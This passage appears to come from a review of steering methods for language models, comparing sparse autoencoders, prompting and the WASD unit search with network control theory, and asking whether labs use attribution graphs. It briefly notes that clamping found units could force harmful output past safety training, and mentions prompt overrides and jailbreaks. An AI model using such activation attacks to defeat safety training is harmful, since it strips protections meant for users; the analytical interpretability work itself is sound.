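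With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA but still did not match prompting. The result also covers only concepts for which the procedure found a good feature, and a developer may need a concept without one. Jørgensen and Hansen add that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair because the model was trained to follow instructions. That is a fair scientific point, but it gives a developer no reason to choose the weaker method.

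Prompting would not have helped with the biography classifier, which takes no instructions. In models that do take instructions, a user who controls part of the prompt can try to override the developer's part, but cannot edit the activations directly.

These comparisons tested single features chosen without a graph, so they do not show whether a map improves steering. A direct test would steer with two equal-sized sets of features from the same dictionary, one chosen from an attribution graph and the other from activity and labels alone, and compare both with a good prompt.

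### From a high success rate to a guarantee

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to seeking a guarantee. They look for a few units that, when held at fixed values, keep the model's next token the same even if the prompt changes. They call these units neurons, but take them from the replacement model behind an attribution graph, so the units are probably transcoder features.

If r is a set of units with their fixed values, x is the original prompt and x′ is a randomly edited version, then the precision of r is

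Prec(r, x) = P[ output on x′ with r held fixed = output on x ]

Yu and colleagues call r sufficient if its precision is at least 0.9. Their search starts with the units that contribute most in the attribution graph. It keeps a unit only if adding it raises the precision, stops once the precision reaches 0.9, and then drops any unit it can do without. The main results are for Gemma-2-2B on a sentiment task and a set of factual sentences:

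| | Sentiment | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, WASD | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Average number of units, WASD | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Precision, top 3 units in the attribution graph | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Precision, top 10 units in the attribution graph | 31.0% | 50.3% |

The gap is large, but it comes partly from how the methods select units, since the search continues until it reaches 90% while the other method takes whichever units contribute most. The table also doesn't show how often the output would survive the same edits with no intervention, which is the simplest comparison. On the sentiment task, fixing ten of the top units did worse than fixing three, so strong interventions on many units may just damage the model.

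The search holds each unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, far outside its normal range. A unit that is sufficient to force an output at that level may contribute little to it in a normal run. Yu and colleagues also warn that too high a multiple would reduce the method to finding a single neuron's preferred output, and the average here is only 1.5 units.

They then tried to make the model continue English prompts in Chinese, using units they had found on four Chinese prompts:

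| Method | Output in Chinese | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASD | 89.4% | 0.29 | 251 |
| Prompting | 60.4% | 0.24 | 1,162 |
| Top 5 units in the attribution graph | 14.8% | 0.22 | 332 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a lower number suggests more fluent writing. The average for prompting is very uncertain, with a margin of error larger than the average. WASD's advantage in similarity is also uncertain, because the two methods' margins overlap.

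This result seems to contradict *AxBench*, where prompting did best. Yu and colleagues appear to have used the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction training, which would often fail to follow a request to write in Chinese, and this probably explains the difference. A comparison on an instruction-trained model would be more useful to developers.

Steering can also have worse side effects than it did here. Yu and colleagues cite work by Sprejer and co-workers on Auto Steer, Goodfire's automated steering tool, as an example of the trade-off between controlling a model's behaviour and preserving its accuracy and coherence.

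More than one response in ten was still not in Chinese, so this did not guarantee Chinese output. Even a perfect record on a sample would give only a statistical guarantee. If a behaviour never fails in n independent tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. The claim would then hold only for prompts like those tested, and people who attack a model look for prompts unlike them.

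Yu and colleagues point out that the method could also help attackers. Someone with access to an open model's activations could search for units that make the model produce harmful text and hold them fixed, regardless of its safety training.

### Driver nodes in biology

All these methods find their targets by examining activations, features or effects on the output. Network control theory is meant to find them from the wiring alone. Biologists became interested in it because they want to know which genes they must control to control the whole cell.

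Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, start from a linear model:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

where x lists the activity of the nodes, A holds the strengths of the edges, u is the set of signals that an experimenter feeds in, and B specifies which nodes receive them. A network is controllable if suitable signals can move it from any state to any other. The nodes that need a signal of their own are the driver nodes, and the smallest possible number of them is

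D = max(N − M, 1)

where N is the number of nodes and M is the size of the largest matching. A matching is a set of edges in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node.

| Network | Nodes | Largest matching | Driver nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A→B→C→D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hub with edges to three targets | 4 | 1 | 3 |

One driver is enough for the chain because the experimenter can change the signal over time. Suppose each node copies the value that the previous node had one step earlier. To give A, B, C and D the values 7, 2, 5 and 1, the experimenter feeds 1, 5, 2 and 7 into A in that order. The hub's targets all receive the same signal at the same time, so the hub can't set them independently. The hub and two of its targets each need their own signal.

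Driver nodes therefore tend not to be hubs. Gene regulatory networks, in which a few regulators control many genes, are hard to control by this standard. Liu and colleagues estimated that controlling these networks requires separate signals to about 80% of their nodes. Yet in 2006, Takahashi and Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells by adding four transcription factors. The two results are compatible because moving a cell from one natural state to another is much easier than being able to put it into every possible state.

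Feedback-vertex-set control has this easier goal. A feedback vertex set is a group of nodes whose removal would leave the network without loops. Fiedler, Mochizuki and colleagues showed in 2013 that, in a broad class of nonlinear systems, forcing these nodes to behave as they would in one of the network's stable states brings all the others into that state too. The experimenter also has to set any nodes that have no incoming edges. In a toggle switch, where two genes suppress each other, controlling either gene is enough, because holding one high drives the other low.

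### Why driver nodes say little about a forward pass

Both methods lose most of their value within a single forward pass. A forward pass has no loops, so its feedback vertex set is empty, and the only nodes left to control are those with no incoming edges. In a language model, these are the prompt tokens, so feedback-vertex-set control amounts to choosing the prompt, which doesn't require a network map. When the model generates a longer text, its output feeds back in as input, and the method would then involve controlling the tokens the model has written.

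The driver-node formula requires only one driver for a chain because a series of signals can pass through the chain, but in a forward pass each unit computes its value only once. In the chain A → B → C → D, setting A also fixes B, C and D, so the experimenter can't choose the four values independently.

The formula also gives an unhelpful answer for a dense network. If every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had an edge to every neuron in the next layer, the largest matching would contain 31 × 14,336 edges, and the driver nodes would be all 14,336 neurons in the first layer. A pruned graph would have a different number of driver nodes, but that number would depend heavily on the pruning.

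Steering rarely requires full control. To change a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", researchers need to move a couple of logits without ruining the rest of the output. The wiring may show which units have a path to those logits, but not how much to change those units or what else the change would affect.

Biologists have raised a broader objection to methods based only on wiring. In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (2016), Gates and Rocha tested these methods on small Boolean networks and on three published models of gene regulation, from the fruit fly, yeast and a flowering plant. The methods sometimes predicted that control needed too many nodes and sometimes too few, and they often picked the wrong ones.

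As with feedforward loops, the wiring does not show whether a target needs both of its inputs or only one. If one input is always on, switching the other controls the target only if the target needs both. Redundant units cause the same problem in language models.

*A Path Already Walked* nevertheless proposes a test in which researchers rank the units of a language model by controllability and check whether the top ones overlap with the steering targets that activation patching identifies. The hypothesis fails if the two sets do not overlap at all. The paper says anyone who tries this must specify the range over which they treat the model as linear, and notes that controllability measures have known weaknesses even in brain research.

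The paper does not include this test, and the closest earlier studies it lists deal with functional networks, modules, neural topology and residual-stream dynamics, not driver nodes. The idea appears to be untested in language models. A fair test would also compare the controllability ranking with a simple ranking by attribution score, since some overlap could arise just because both favour well-connected units. The controllability ranking might also miss some good targets, because a graph of attention heads has no node for a direction in a model's activations, and Arditi and co-workers, cited in the paper, traced refusal to a single such direction.

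### Use by laboratories

It is unclear whether any AI company bases decisions about its models on attribution graphs. None of the research papers above describes a company that released, delayed or altered a model because of one. The obvious place to report such a decision would be a system card, the document that a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, but whether any 2026 system card does so remains an open question.

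Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic write that their methods can sometimes flag worrying reasoning that is not clear from a model's responses. But Hanna and colleagues pointed out in late 2025 that the work on refusals, jailbreaks and unfaithful reasoning consisted of case studies, and that nobody had yet used circuits to study these behaviours systematically. To justify a decision about a model, a company would need to know how often a warning from a graph is correct, and how often a graph looks harmless when the model is not.
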